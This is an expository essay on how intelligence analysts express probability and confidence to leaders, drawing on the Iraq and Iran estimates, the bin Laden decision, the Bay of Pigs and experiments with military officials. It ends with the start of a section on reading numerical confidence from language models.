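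The 2002 US National Intelligence Estimate "Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction" assigned high confidence to the judgments that Iraq had forbidden chemical and biological weapons, that it was continuing all its weapons programs and expanding some, and that US intelligence was failing to detect parts of these programs. The main text, however, put Iraq's chemical stockpile at probably 100 tons or more while citing "little specific information" on it.

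If "high" described the evidence, it is hard to reconcile with that admission. If it described likelihood, the analysts meant only that they thought the weapons very probably existed, perhaps because of Saddam Hussein's past actions. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that one reader could have taken "high confidence" to mean a 90 percent chance, and another could have taken it to mean that most analysts agreed on a 60 percent chance.

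The other two levels were no clearer. KSL, a Utah broadcaster, reported that the "moderate" item was the judgment that Iraq had no nuclear weapon yet but was "likely" to have one by 2007 to 2009, so a single rating covered one judgment about the present and another about the future. The "low" items were questions, such as whether Saddam would secretly attack the United States. Yet the main text said Iraq "probably would" attempt such attacks if it feared for the regime's survival, and readers had to work out how far the "low" rating weakened "probably".

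The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that the public version left out the confidence box and the dissenting opinions of the State Department, the Department of Energy and the Air Force. Where agencies disagreed, it referred to what "most analysts" believed. Its readers therefore could not tell that the agencies had low confidence in their ability to predict when Saddam would use his weapons.

The analysts were wrong about the weapons, but Michael Morell, later the CIA's deputy director, thought it was worse that they "did not rigorously ask themselves how confident they were in their judgments" (quoted in Friedman and Zeckhauser). Asking that question could have shown them how much they were relying on assumptions about Saddam.

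### Rules for keeping the two apart

After the September 11 attacks and the Iraq estimate, Congress passed an intelligence reform law in 2004. It requires reviewers to check whether intelligence reports "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". In 2007 ODNI made this a rule for analysts in the first version of its directive ICD 203. The directive required them to state their level of confidence and explain the basis for it, but did not define the levels.

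Most agencies adopted the ratings high, moderate and low but disagreed about how to choose between them. According to the National Intelligence University researchers, all gave the most weight to source quality. Some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk that an adversary was deceiving them. Different agencies could therefore give the same evidence different ratings.

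Definitions alone did not solve the problem. The 2007 estimate on Iran explained both likelihood and confidence in its front matter, but its key judgments used "confidence" 19 times to convey how probable a statement was, by Friedman and Zeckhauser's count. It never gave both ratings for the same statement. The analysts mostly used confidence for past events, such as Iran's halt to its weapons program in 2003, and likelihood for future ones. They had "moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted the program by mid-2007, but a president could not tell whether they thought the chance of a restart was closer to 20 percent or 60 percent.

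Senior readers complained about such statements. In June 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered analysts to put likelihood and confidence in separate statements in the President's Daily Brief and the National Intelligence Council's reports. He described analytic confidence as the "degree of conviction" in a judgment, reflecting mainly how far analysts trusted their sources. This explanation may not have helped much, because conviction is easy to mistake for likelihood: people are usually convinced of what they think is almost certainly true.

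The 2015 version of ICD 203 extended the separation to all agencies. ODNI also asks analysts to name the causes of their uncertainty and, where appropriate, the signs that would change it. This helps a leader more than the word "moderate" because it shows what further evidence to ask for. The rule about separate sentences is easier to enforce but less useful, since even the hostage message would satisfy it.

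British analysts now work with a shared definition and a standard method. The UK government defines analytical confidence as the "soundness and stability of the foundations" of a likelihood estimate. To choose a rating of high, moderate or low, analysts consider three criteria:

- **Information base:** the information and sources behind the assessment.
- **Analytical rigour:** how the analysts examined that information.
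- **Complexity and volatility:** how the subject affects the assessment, for example because the situation is changing fast.

One rating for all three can hide why confidence is low and whether analysts could raise it, which is what a leader most needs to know. "Low" might mean that nobody has yet photographed the compound, which a drone could do by tomorrow, or that the captors change their plans every few hours, in which case no amount of surveillance would help. The British rules address this by requiring a supporting statement that gives the source of the uncertainty, its effect and, where appropriate, how the analysts could become more confident.

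### Should the ratings survive?

The National Intelligence University researchers finished their paper in about 2019, four years after the new ICD 203, and found that analysts and their readers were still confused. Agencies were still issuing new or revised guidance in December 2018. Most reports seemed to give "moderate" confidence by default, which would make the rating nearly useless for distinguishing sound estimates from weak ones. One analyst had written on an internal forum that colleagues were trying to communicate "on one scale concepts that require at least two scales".

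They set out four options and asked readers to choose:

- **Reinforce the ratings:** keep them, define them clearly for all agencies, and test the guidance before adopting it.
- **Refine them:** rebuild the concept, which came from statistics and may not suit judgments that involve little data.
- **Replace them:** find another way to express uncertainty.
- **Do nothing.**

The researchers doubted that better guidance on confidence ratings would be enough, because reinforcing the ratings assumes that the idea behind them is sound. The British rules come closest to this option. The researchers also saw AI and advanced analytics, which offer new ways to calculate and convey uncertainty, as a reason to re-examine the question.

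They used an invented example to show that likelihood and confidence are hard to separate. They found it plausible for an analyst to write that Sylvania "probably" will invade Freedonia tomorrow and add "moderate confidence", but "nonsensical" to write that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade and add "low confidence". Whether they are right depends on what the confidence rating measures.

### Three things that confidence can mean

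Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that analytic confidence combines three separate matters:

- **Reliability of the available evidence:** how far the estimate rests on facts about this case rather than on what the analyst assumed beforehand.
- **Range of reasonable opinion:** how widely informed people could differ about the right figure.
- **Responsiveness to new information:** how much the estimate might change if analysts kept working on it for a given time.

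A language model's certainty about its own answer is something else again.

If "low confidence" means weak evidence, it can make sense to pair it with a near-certain judgment, though the university's researchers rejected that pairing. A doctor with no evidence about a particular patient may still tell her that she almost certainly does not have a rare disease, because so few people have it. Michael Hayden's low-confidence briefing on al-Kibar followed the same pattern.

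The Sylvania example sounds absurd mainly because invasions are rare. An analyst therefore needs strong evidence to be almost certain that Sylvania will invade tomorrow, but hardly any to be almost certain that it will *not*.

If "low confidence" means that the estimate could easily change, the researchers have a much better case. Suppose that analysts put the chance of an invasion at 97 percent today. If they expected tomorrow's estimate to be lower on average, they should already have lowered today's, so the possible estimates for tomorrow must average 97 percent. Let $x$ be the chance that tomorrow's estimate is 50 percent or less. Even if it rises to 100 percent in every other case, the average cannot exceed

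$$0.5x + 1(1-x) = 1 - 0.5x.$$

Suppose analysts put a judgment at 97 percent but see a chance $x$ that they will soon put it at 50 percent or lower. Their future estimate can then average at most $1 - 0.5x$. Their current estimate should equal that average, so $x$ can be at most 0.06. Analysts who say "97 percent, but there's a good chance we'll soon think it's no better than even" are therefore contradicting themselves.

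The three meanings also matter for different parts of a decision. In standard decision theory, a 60 percent chance justifies the same gamble whether the evidence for it is strong or weak. Responsiveness shows whether waiting could improve the choice. Weak evidence and wide disagreement have more to do with whether a leader can justify using force. American courts reflect this by excluding hearsay, however convincing, and usually requiring a unanimous jury to convict.

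### How officials used the distinctions

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether these differences affect real officials. In August 2016 they surveyed 223 military officers and civilian officials at the National War College in Washington, 88 percent of those they approached. Each participant read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist leader, and a proposal to restrict air travel because of a reported plot.

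In the rescue scenario, participants read that analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a compound at either 60 or 75 percent. They also read whether the analysts had little or much reliable evidence, whether the analysts disagreed significantly, and whether further investigation could substantially change the assessment. The researchers varied all four details at random. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, whether leaders should approve the action, whether they should gather more information first, and whether the action would be ethically problematic or hard to defend in public.

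A higher probability, less disagreement and a more settled estimate each increased support for acting. Better evidence seemed to increase it too, but that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Responsiveness affected willingness to wait about twice as much as it affected any other answer.

The table shows average support for gathering more information first:

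| | Estimate could change | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Significant disagreement | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Little disagreement | 5.19 | 4.31 |

When analysts expected to learn more, officials wanted to wait, whether or not the analysts disagreed. When there was little more to learn, disagreement raised support for waiting by 0.70 points. Friedman and Zeckhauser call this way of deciding sensible, but waiting brings the leader no closer to the truth if the estimate won't change. The officials may have hoped the analysts would settle their differences, or just felt uneasy about ordering a raid while advisers disagreed.

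These officials read full sentences about the evidence, the disagreement and the prospects for learning more, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have understood a bare "moderate confidence". *Probability and confidence* (Duke, 2023) tested the labels on people reading about three overseas military operations. In experiments with 275 and 796 participants, showing the numerical range for a probability word helped people interpret the word, but they still misinterpreted the confidence level. In another experiment, with 510 people, participants' approval of the operation matched the confidence level more closely when they were told why the analyst was uncertain. Together, the two studies favor the British supporting statement over the rating it accompanies.

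People can also make these distinctions when they forecast. Friedman and Zeckhauser asked 1,000 people recruited online to make political forecasts and rate all three kinds of confidence on a five-point scale. Respondents gave all three the same rating only 17 percent of the time. On Hillary Clinton's chances in the 2016 election, they tended to say that they had plenty of reliable evidence and were unlikely to change their minds, but that reasonable people could disagree.

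### When to wait

Suppose a leader is considering two hostage rescues, one at a farmhouse and one at a warehouse, each with a 60 percent chance of success. Analysts have checked everything they can about the farmhouse, and that estimate will not change. The warehouse estimate depends on an informant's report that is as likely to be true as false. The chance of success there is 90 percent if the report is true and 30 percent if it is false, which averages to 60 percent. An officer can check the report by tomorrow.

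Count a successful raid as +1, a failure as −1 and no raid as 0. Acting today is worth the same in both places:

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-1) = 0.2.$$

Waiting a day at no cost adds nothing at the farmhouse, where the leader will face the same odds tomorrow. At the warehouse, the leader can go ahead if the report is true, which is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and call off the raid if it is false, which is worth 0. The average is

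$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.4.$$

Checking the report doubles the value of the warehouse operation, so the leader can accept some risk from the delay. If there is a probability $d$ that the captors move the hostages overnight and end the chance of a rescue, waiting is worth $0.4(1-d)$, which is better than acting today as long as $d$ is below 50 percent. At the farmhouse, any such risk is a reason to go now.

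A report that could change the estimate is worth waiting for only if it could also change the decision. Suppose the report could move the warehouse estimate only to 70 or 50 percent. At 70 the raid is worth 0.4, and at 50 it is worth nothing, the same as not going. The average is 0.2, which is what the raid is worth now, so the leader gains nothing by waiting.

The leader could not reliably learn any of this from a confidence level of high, moderate or low. Analysts might rate the farmhouse estimate "low" because their evidence is poor and they cannot get more, and the warehouse estimate "low" because it depends on one unchecked report. The leader should act at once on the farmhouse estimate, but wait for the report to be checked before acting on the warehouse estimate.

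*Re-envisioning and Calibrating Certainty, Probability, and Confidence in Qualitative Analytic Judgments* (Levin, 2025) argues that numerical probability suits such one-off cases poorly. Levin's example is a man who went to 4 of the 17 parties he was invited to, or 24 percent. He accepted 3 of 5 invitations from his wife's friends, 1 of 5 from his own friends and none of 7 from colleagues. So the chance that he goes to the next party could be 60, 20 or 0 percent, depending on the host. Levin proposes that analysts instead judge their "analytic certainty" by mapping the arguments for and against a conclusion.

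Such a map could well improve the reasoning, but the example does not show that analysts should do without numbers. The 24 percent is the average of the other three figures, weighted by how often each kind of host sent an invitation. It is a reasonable estimate for someone who doesn't know the host, and they could get a better one with a phone call. An analyst can report both facts in one sentence.

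### The search for bin Laden

In fall 2010, American intelligence officials first told President Obama that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama asked them to look for other ways to find out who was inside. By spring 2011 they had no useful methods left and still had not identified the occupants, and every week of delay increased the risk that bin Laden would notice the surveillance or leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser conclude that the prospect of learning more by waiting was the only major element of the uncertainty that had changed, and that this change was decisive. Obama had moved from the position of the leader with the warehouse to that of the leader with the farmhouse.

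President Bush had more time in 2007. Analysts thought the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar was years away from producing material for a weapon, so he lost little by continuing to study it. Israel bombed it later that year. Friedman and Zeckhauser say in one passage that analysts had no reliable evidence for their view of al-Kibar, and in another that the analysts' evidence was more reliable than the evidence on Abbottabad. The passages may refer to different claims, since it is easier to show that a building is a reactor than that it belongs to a weapons program. A rating of the evidence is therefore of little use unless the analyst says which claim the evidence supports.

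*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) describes three hypothetical messages that Obama could have received in April 2011. All three put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 70 percent, but they differ in what the analysts expect to learn within a month. The table shows each message's value, using the payoffs from the hostage example. It counts a raid as successful if bin Laden is there and assumes that waiting does not reduce the payoffs.

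| What analysts expect to believe in a month | Act now | Wait | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 70 or 80 percent, all equally likely | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 80 percent (a 75% chance), 50 percent (20%), or certain that he is absent (5%) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Certain that he is there (35%), certain that he is absent (15%), or still 70 percent (50%) | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

Obama instead got conflicting probabilities. At a meeting in March, according to the journalist Mark Bowden, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance as high as 95 percent and Morell put it at 60. Most people put it at about 80, but some went as low as 40 or 30. Obama later complained that he had been given "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" rather than useful information, and by several accounts he concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty.

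Friedman and Zeckhauser think Obama could have done better with simple arithmetic. If 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent seem equally credible, a leader who has to act now should use their average, about 69 percent. A lower figure gives extra weight to the low estimates, which in this case deserved it less. The lowest came from a "red team", a group whose job was to look for holes in the evidence. Morell told Obama that he was deliberately estimating low because of what had happened with Iraq.

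*The Point Of Probabilities*, an essay on the economist John Kay's website, offers another reading, in which Obama was recognizing that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, rather than putting the probability at 50 percent. His own words are consistent with both readings. A week after the raid he called it "a 55-45 situation" on television, and then explained that "we could not say definitively that bin Laden was there".

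The difference between 50 and 69 percent probably did not change the outcome, since Obama approved the raid anyway. It would have mattered to a president who wanted a 60 percent chance before risking American troops in Pakistan.

Averaging works only if the advisers have seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5 percent chance that a country will attack its neighbor. One discovers secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30 percent, while the other discovers unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40. The average is 35 percent, but neither analyst has taken account of the other's discovery. Odds of 5 percent are 1 to 19. The arms imports raise them to 3 to 7, which multiplies them by about 8.1, and the exercises raise them to 2 to 3, which multiplies them by about 12.7. If the two discoveries are independent pieces of evidence,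 the combined odds are

$$\frac{1}{19} \times 8.1 \times 12.7 \approx 5.4,$$

or a chance of about 84 percent. A leader who averaged the two estimates would badly underestimate the danger.

Friedman told NPR that analysts could have told Obama that they put the chance at 65 percent, that individual estimates ranged from 40 to 95, and that after nine months of watching the compound and some 40 reviews "this is probably the best we're going to do". When the interviewer objected that a president would ask who had given the low figure, Friedman replied that the president should ask. Obama did ask Morell why his estimate was so far below the team leader's. Morell explained that the counterterrorism officers trusted their methods after a run of successes, while the Iraq estimate had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. He said they were all looking at the same intelligence. That meant nobody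 was holding back a discovery that would have raised the combined estimate, so averaging the figures was reasonable.

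## How leaders read words and numbers

In February 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, evaluated a CIA plan to overthrow Fidel Castro by landing about a thousand Cuban exiles on the island. The chiefs listed several shortcomings but told Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs on April 17, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

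Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the evaluation, later said he had meant "fair" as a warning, much as a C on a test means a fair performance. *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) describes how differently others understood it. General David Shoup, who led the Marine Corps and sat with the Joint Chiefs, said afterwards that the plan "should have accomplished the mission". Supporters of the invasion kept citing the phrase in their briefing papers. President Kennedy came to believe that the Joint Chiefs had endorsed the plan, and later complained that they "had just sat there nodding, saying it would work".

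People seem to have read their own opinion of the plan into the word. On February 7 officials from the White House, the CIA and two departments discussed the evaluation, and nobody questioned whether the plan was sound, according to a memo quoted in an A-Mark Foundation chronology. Later that month Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge of the operation, wrote that the exiles had "a good chance of overthrowing" Castro, according to the same chronology. McNamara may have been an exception. He recalled that he knew the Joint Chiefs thought the plan would probably fail, but supported it because he expected no better opportunity. However, he said this after the defeat, and the evaluation he had read in February also included a "favorable assessment" of the chances of initial success.

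The evidence for what Gray meant is not very strong. About fifteen years later he told the historian Peter Wyden that the Joint Chiefs had put the odds at roughly three in ten, and that he still regretted not insisting on figures. By then he knew how the invasion had ended, which gave him a reason to remember a warning. The evaluation contains no odds. "Fair" may not have been Gray's word, since his superior, General Earle Wheeler, apparently suggested it and then left the odds out of his own report to the chairman. *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, an online essay, gives a different figure for what the adviser had in mind, 25 percent, which it takes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*.

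Gray's odds would have helped Kennedy only if he had known which outcome they described. In the main memorandum, "fair chance" refers to "ultimate success", which the Joint Chiefs thought would depend on a large popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. In the study behind it, the phrase refers to holding a beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government and encourage uprisings, which was one of the exiles' three tasks. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* says the plan had a fair chance *if* significant local support developed within two days. A 30 percent chance given local support would be only a 15 percent chance overall if the plan had an even chance of getting that support and no chance without it.

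The evaluation also concerned a different landing from the one carried out. The original plan was to land near the town of Trinidad, from which a defeated force could escape to the mountains and join the guerrillas. Kennedy paid particular attention to this fallback when he discussed the evaluation on February 8. A fallback makes failure less damaging, so a leader can reasonably accept lower odds of success. But Kennedy found the Trinidad plan too conspicuous, and the CIA moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, about 80 miles away. The Joint Chiefs preferred this to two other alternatives but thought it less likely to succeed than the original plan. When Kennedy asked Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, about the new plan's chances, Burke said about 50 percent.

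Kennedy heard a number before the invasion and let preparations continue. The episode is good evidence that a vague phrase lets people who disagree each believe the experts support them, but much weaker evidence that a percentage would have stopped the invasion.

### What readers take from a probability word

No official table defined "fair chance", but readers also depart from the official definitions of words that do have them. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser used a 1990 review by Mosteller and Youtz to find out how people typically interpret these words. The table compares those interpretations with the American scale.

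| Term | Typical reading | ICD 203 range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 86% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 85% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 69% | 55–80% |
| Even chance | 50% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 16% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 8% | 5–20% |

Readers hardly distinguish "almost certain" from "very likely", although the official scale allows at most a 5 percent chance of being wrong for the first and up to 20 percent for the second. The mismatch on "unlikely" is more dangerous. An analyst who follows the scale can call a 40 percent chance of civilian deaths "unlikely", while a typical reader will think of about one chance in six. These interpretations are averages, and individual readers can differ widely, as Kent's colleagues did.

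A table at the front of a report that defines probability words helps only readers who remember it. The Defense Intelligence Agency's 2015 guidance would require them to learn 34 terms, by Friedman and colleagues' count. Putting the numerical range next to each word is easier for readers, and it helped people in Duke's experiments. But readers still have to guess where in the range the probability lies, which matters to a leader whose threshold for acting falls inside it.

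### The illusion of rigor

A single percentage would solve that problem, but critics worry that it would suggest too much precision. Mark Lowenthal, whose textbook on intelligence is widely used, warns that numbers convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". A 2007 National Intelligence Estimate said that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Even the Defense Intelligence Agency, which put percentages on its judgments in the 1970s, told its analysts in 2015 that it "does not condone" them.

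Friedman and colleagues call this concern the illusions-of-rigor thesis. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Estimates of what will happen in war and politics rest largely on subjective judgment.
2. A percentage makes such an estimate look better founded than a word does.
3. Leaders are more willing to take risks when an estimate looks well founded.
4. Therefore, leaders who receive percentages will take risks that the evidence does not justify.

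Some people argue that nobody can usefully estimate the chances that a plan will succeed. James Mattis, a general who later became defense secretary, wrote in 2008 that it was "not scientifically possible" to predict accurately how a military action would turn out. Friedman replies that if this were true in the strongest sense, nobody could say that one plan was more likely to succeed than another, and most policy debates would be pointless. A general who recommends a plan has already made some judgment about its chances.

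Advisers can hide that judgment by comparing the options only with each other. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan, which he said offered "the best prospect for success". But the best option may still be unlikely to succeed. President Obama also needed to know whether the soldiers would improve the odds enough to justify sending them, and McChrystal's report did not explicitly address that.

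The second premise is plausible, since people associate percentages with measurement. The third has some support from experiments on ambiguity aversion, in which people prefer betting on known probabilities to betting on unclear ones. The War College survey on analytic confidence also provides weak support for it.

The conclusion still doesn't follow, because a leader who doesn't get a percentage will usually get a word instead. Words can also encourage risk-taking, as "fair" seems to have done in 1961. Even if percentages make leaders somewhat bolder because they look scientific, words might make them bolder still by letting them imagine better odds. Only an experiment comparing the two can show which effect is larger.

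### What happened when officials read percentages

Friedman and colleagues ran such an experiment in August 2015 with 208 students at the National War College, three-quarters of whom were military officers, and 1,458 Americans recruited online. Each participant read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. The researchers gave each probability word a range of percentages, then randomly assigned participants to read the chances either as words or as the midpoints of those ranges. "Likely", for example, became 65 percent.

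The odds came in pessimistic, neutral and optimistic versions. In the rescue, the chance that the hostages were at the suspected compound was 50, 65 or 80 percent. Participants used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and for waiting to gather more information. Another 199 students at Air University, also an American military college, read only the neutral version of the rescue.

If percentages create an illusion of rigor, they should increase support for acting. The table shows how average support changed when participants read percentages instead of words. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

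| Scenario | War College | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Hostage rescue, neutral version | −0.92* | −0.98* |
| Hostage rescue, all versions | −0.32 | −0.74* |
| Drone strike, all versions | −0.08 | −0.35* |
| Aid to local forces, all versions | +0.09 | −0.26* |
| All scenarios | −0.10 | −0.45* |

At Air University, support for the rescue was also significantly lower with percentages (4.52) than with words (5.33). Percentages did not significantly increase support for acting in any scenario or version.

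Friedman and colleagues say their results "roundly contradict" the illusion-of-rigor argument, which is fair for its prediction that numbers make people bolder. The opposite claim, that numbers make officials more cautious, has narrower support. With all scenarios combined, percentages made almost no difference at the War College, and the only significant change there was a drop in the neutral rescue scenario. But drops of similar size appeared in the same scenario at Air University and online, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

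Percentages did not raise support when the odds were good, and they reduced it most when the odds were in between. These results also do not fit a subtler version of the argument, that percentages make people give too much weight to whatever the analysts say. If percentages did this, good odds would look better and bad odds would look worse.

Participants who read percentages were more willing to wait, although critics might expect leaders to stop looking for information once they have a precise figure. At Air University, average support for gathering more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Waiting can still be a mistake.

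In both formats of the experiment's neutral rescue scenario, participants also read that the analysts considered their judgments subjective and based on incomplete information. That warning may have prevented an illusion of rigor that "65 percent" would have created by itself. The experiment therefore supports giving leaders a percentage with a plain statement of its basis, but it doesn't show that a percentage alone would be harmless.

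It is also unclear why percentages made people more cautious. The researchers considered whether the numbers had confused them, but participants who read numbers felt slightly, though not significantly, more confident about their decisions. The typical readings from the 1990 review suggest another explanation. The table applies them to the neutral rescue.

| Judgment in the scenario | Word | Percentage shown | Typical reading of the word |
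|---|---|---|---|
| The hostages are in the compound | Likely | 65% | 69% |
| If so, soldiers can bring them out alive | Very likely | 80% | 85% |
| The captors will kill or wound American soldiers | Even chance | 50% | 50% |
| The raid will kill or wound civilians | Unlikely | 35% | 16% |

Based on the percentages, the chance of a successful rescue is 0.65 × 0.80, or 52 percent. With the typical readings of the words, it is 0.69 × 0.85, or about 59 percent, and the risk to civilians looks less than half as large. If participants read the words in the usual way, the raid looked better to them than the one the analysts had in mind. This would explain at least part of the drop in support, even if numbers didn't make participants more cautious. This is a guess, because participants also saw a scale that ranked the words, which may have changed how they read them. But it is a reason to give a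 plan's risks in numbers as well as its chance of success.

Obama's reaction to the estimates about bin Laden also does not fit the argument that numbers create an illusion of rigor. When his advisers gave him percentages, he reportedly said that the discussion had produced "not more certainty but more confusion". James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, later said that he did not find percentages of confidence particularly meaningful, because "in the end it's all subjective judgment anyway". Both men knew that the numbers were subjective, but they did not know what to do with them.

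### When officials supply the numbers themselves

Leaders and their advisers also have to make their own estimates, and Friedman and colleagues found better support for critics of percentages when they studied this task. In a second experiment, the same War College students and another 1,561 people online judged the chances that 35 statements were true. Thirty were about facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and five were forecasts. Some participants answered in percentages, and others chose from seven probability words.

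Participants who used percentages were less accurate than those who used words. Their average Brier scores were 14 percent higher among the officials and 11 percent higher among the online participants. They also gave more extreme answers. The officials' estimates averaged 26 points away from 50 percent when they used numbers and 19 points away when they used words, and this extra certainty accounted for the difference in accuracy.

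Friedman and colleagues suggest that people who are nearly sure start from 100 percent and come down a little, to 95 or 90. If they have to use words instead, they may choose "very likely" to leave some room for doubt, but that phrase also covers much lower probabilities.

But the scoring may have produced part of the difference. The seven words divided the scale into equal ranges, so "almost certain" covered everything from 86 to 100 percent. In ordinary speech, people may save that phrase for something closer to 100. Suppose that two people both feel 90 percent sure of a set of statements, 70 percent of which are true. One writes "90 percent", which falls in the top range and counts as 93 percent, the middle of that range. The other writes "very likely", which counts as 79 percent. Using the earlier formula for the expected Brier score, their scores are

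$$0.7 \times 0.3 + (0.93 - 0.7)^2 \approx 0.263 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.7 \times 0.3 + (0.79 - 0.7)^2 \approx 0.218.$$

The person who used the number scores about a fifth worse, although both believed the same thing. The researchers knew of this problem and also scored the answers in several other ways. The officials' disadvantage from using percentages shrank from 14 to 6 percent with the typical readings from the 1990 review, and to 8 percent with the ICD 203 ranges. The effect remained, but its size depends heavily on what the words are taken to mean.

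The difference was also concentrated among the weakest participants. Without the worst-scoring quarter, it fell to 5 percent among officials and 3 percent among online participants. Among people who scored better than the median, it was no longer statistically significant. This fits the effects of rounding in the Good Judgment Project's forecasts, since numbers preserve both a good judge's knowledge and a poor judge's exaggerations.

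### How often nearly certain officials were right

Friedman's 2025 study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, measured officials' overconfidence on a much larger scale. It covers 63,130 estimates that 1,894 military officers and civilian officials made between 2015 and 2023. The participants came from more than forty NATO allies and partner countries and were attending either NATO's defense college or military colleges in the United States, Canada and Norway. Most questions concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spent more on defense than the rest of the world combined.

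The table compares the officials' numerical estimates with those of two other groups. The online respondents took the same survey as one of the War College classes, while the Good Judgment Project's forecasters answered different questions.

| Stated probability | Officials: share true | Online respondents: share true | Good Judgment forecasters: share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
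| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

When officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 57 or 58 percent of the time (the article gives both figures). When they expressed certainty by answering 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

The statements that officials rated as more likely were true more often, so the officials did know something. But they overstated their certainty so much that it canceled out the benefit of that knowledge. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them scored worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering "50 percent" to everything. If they had made every estimate less extreme, 96 percent would have done better.

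Officials who answered in words were also overconfident. The statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68 percent of the time. Friedman concludes that the format made no meaningful difference. This finding and that of the 2017 experiment can both be true because they concern different questions. Officials were overconfident in both formats, but they could still have been somewhat more overconfident when they used numbers.

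The officials also tended to believe whatever statement they were asked about. For example, some judged how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while others judged how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. Rational answers to the two versions should add up to about 100 percent, but across 280 such pairs the average answers added up to 110 percent. A leader who asks how likely a raid is to succeed may therefore get a higher figure than one who asks how likely it is to fail and subtracts from 100. Asking some advisers one version and other advisers the opposite would be an easy way to check.

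Before answering, a random group of 689 officials spent an average of two minutes reading a short explanation, with a graph, of how overconfident earlier participants had been. They learned that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 officials who did not read the explanation. Almost all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers.

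That is a good result for two minutes, but the average official still did worse than someone who always answered "50 percent". The officials did not become noticeably better at telling true statements from false ones. They also took the survey immediately after reading the explanation, so the study doesn't show whether the effect would last until their next real decision.

Friedman advises officials to treat a judgment that something is likely as closer to 60 percent than 90, and to correct other people's advice in the same way. This may be a sensible starting point with an adviser whose record nobody has checked, but it could do harm if applied to everyone. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found the analysts underconfident. Lowering those analysts' 90 percent to 60 would make good estimates worse. The size of the correction should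 depend on the adviser's record with similar questions.

### From colonels to heads of government

None of these experiments tested presidents or prime ministers. The 407 officials in the 2017 study were mostly American officers at about the rank of colonel, and 73 percent of the participants in the 2025 study were serving military personnel. People at this level advise political leaders more often than they make the final decision, so they are good stand-ins for a leader's advisers. Their overconfidence is therefore a direct concern for the leader.

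The participants are less certain stand-ins for the leader, but there are reasons to take the results seriously. The overconfidence appeared in all nineteen classes in the 2025 study, among soldiers and civilians, Americans and foreigners. Members of the public showed it to a similar degree. A bias this common probably affects elected leaders too. The two groups also responded similarly to percentages in the neutral rescue scenario, although the online respondents reacted more strongly across the full set.

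The studies differ from real decisions by leaders more in their setting than in their participants. Participants spent minutes on imaginary decisions or factual questions, with no one to consult. A head of government can question the analysts, compare several advisers and ask for more work, and may have to answer publicly for a failure. Friedman accepts that his surveys capture quick intuitions rather than careful analysis. He argues that intuitions still matter because they shape later thinking and because leaders often rely on them. Members of George W. Bush's administration, for example, made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq.

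Discussion with advisers may not correct the leader's first impression either. Groups with varied opinions can reduce individual errors, but groups whose members already agree may become more extreme. Discussions among Kennedy's many advisers did not establish what "fair" meant.

The experiments are therefore more useful for choosing between formats than for predicting what a particular leader will do. They give little reason to withhold percentages for fear that leaders will act rashly, as long as the advice also explains how uncertain its basis is. They support much more strongly the need to ask where a percentage came from, since officials who said "90 percent" were right little more than half the time.

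## The confidence a language model states as a number

Language models, like human officials, will give a percentage if asked for one, and researchers can check those percentages against thousands of questions with known answers. The results depend partly on how researchers get the percentage, because there are several ways to get a probability from a model and they often give different numbers.

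### Three ways to get a probability

Suppose a model is asked who led the US Marine Corps in February 1961 and correctly answers "David Shoup". The figures below are invented to illustrate real methods.

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose it gave "David" 0.80, "Sh" 0.60 and "oup" 0.98. The product, 0.47, is the probability of that exact wording. Longer answers have smaller products, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead:

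$$(0.80 \times 0.60 \times 0.98)^{1/3} \approx 0.78.$$

Both figures depend on wording as well as on knowledge. The token "David" gets a lower probability if the model could just as well have written "General Shoup", although the answer is no less certain. Many users of commercial models also cannot see token probabilities.

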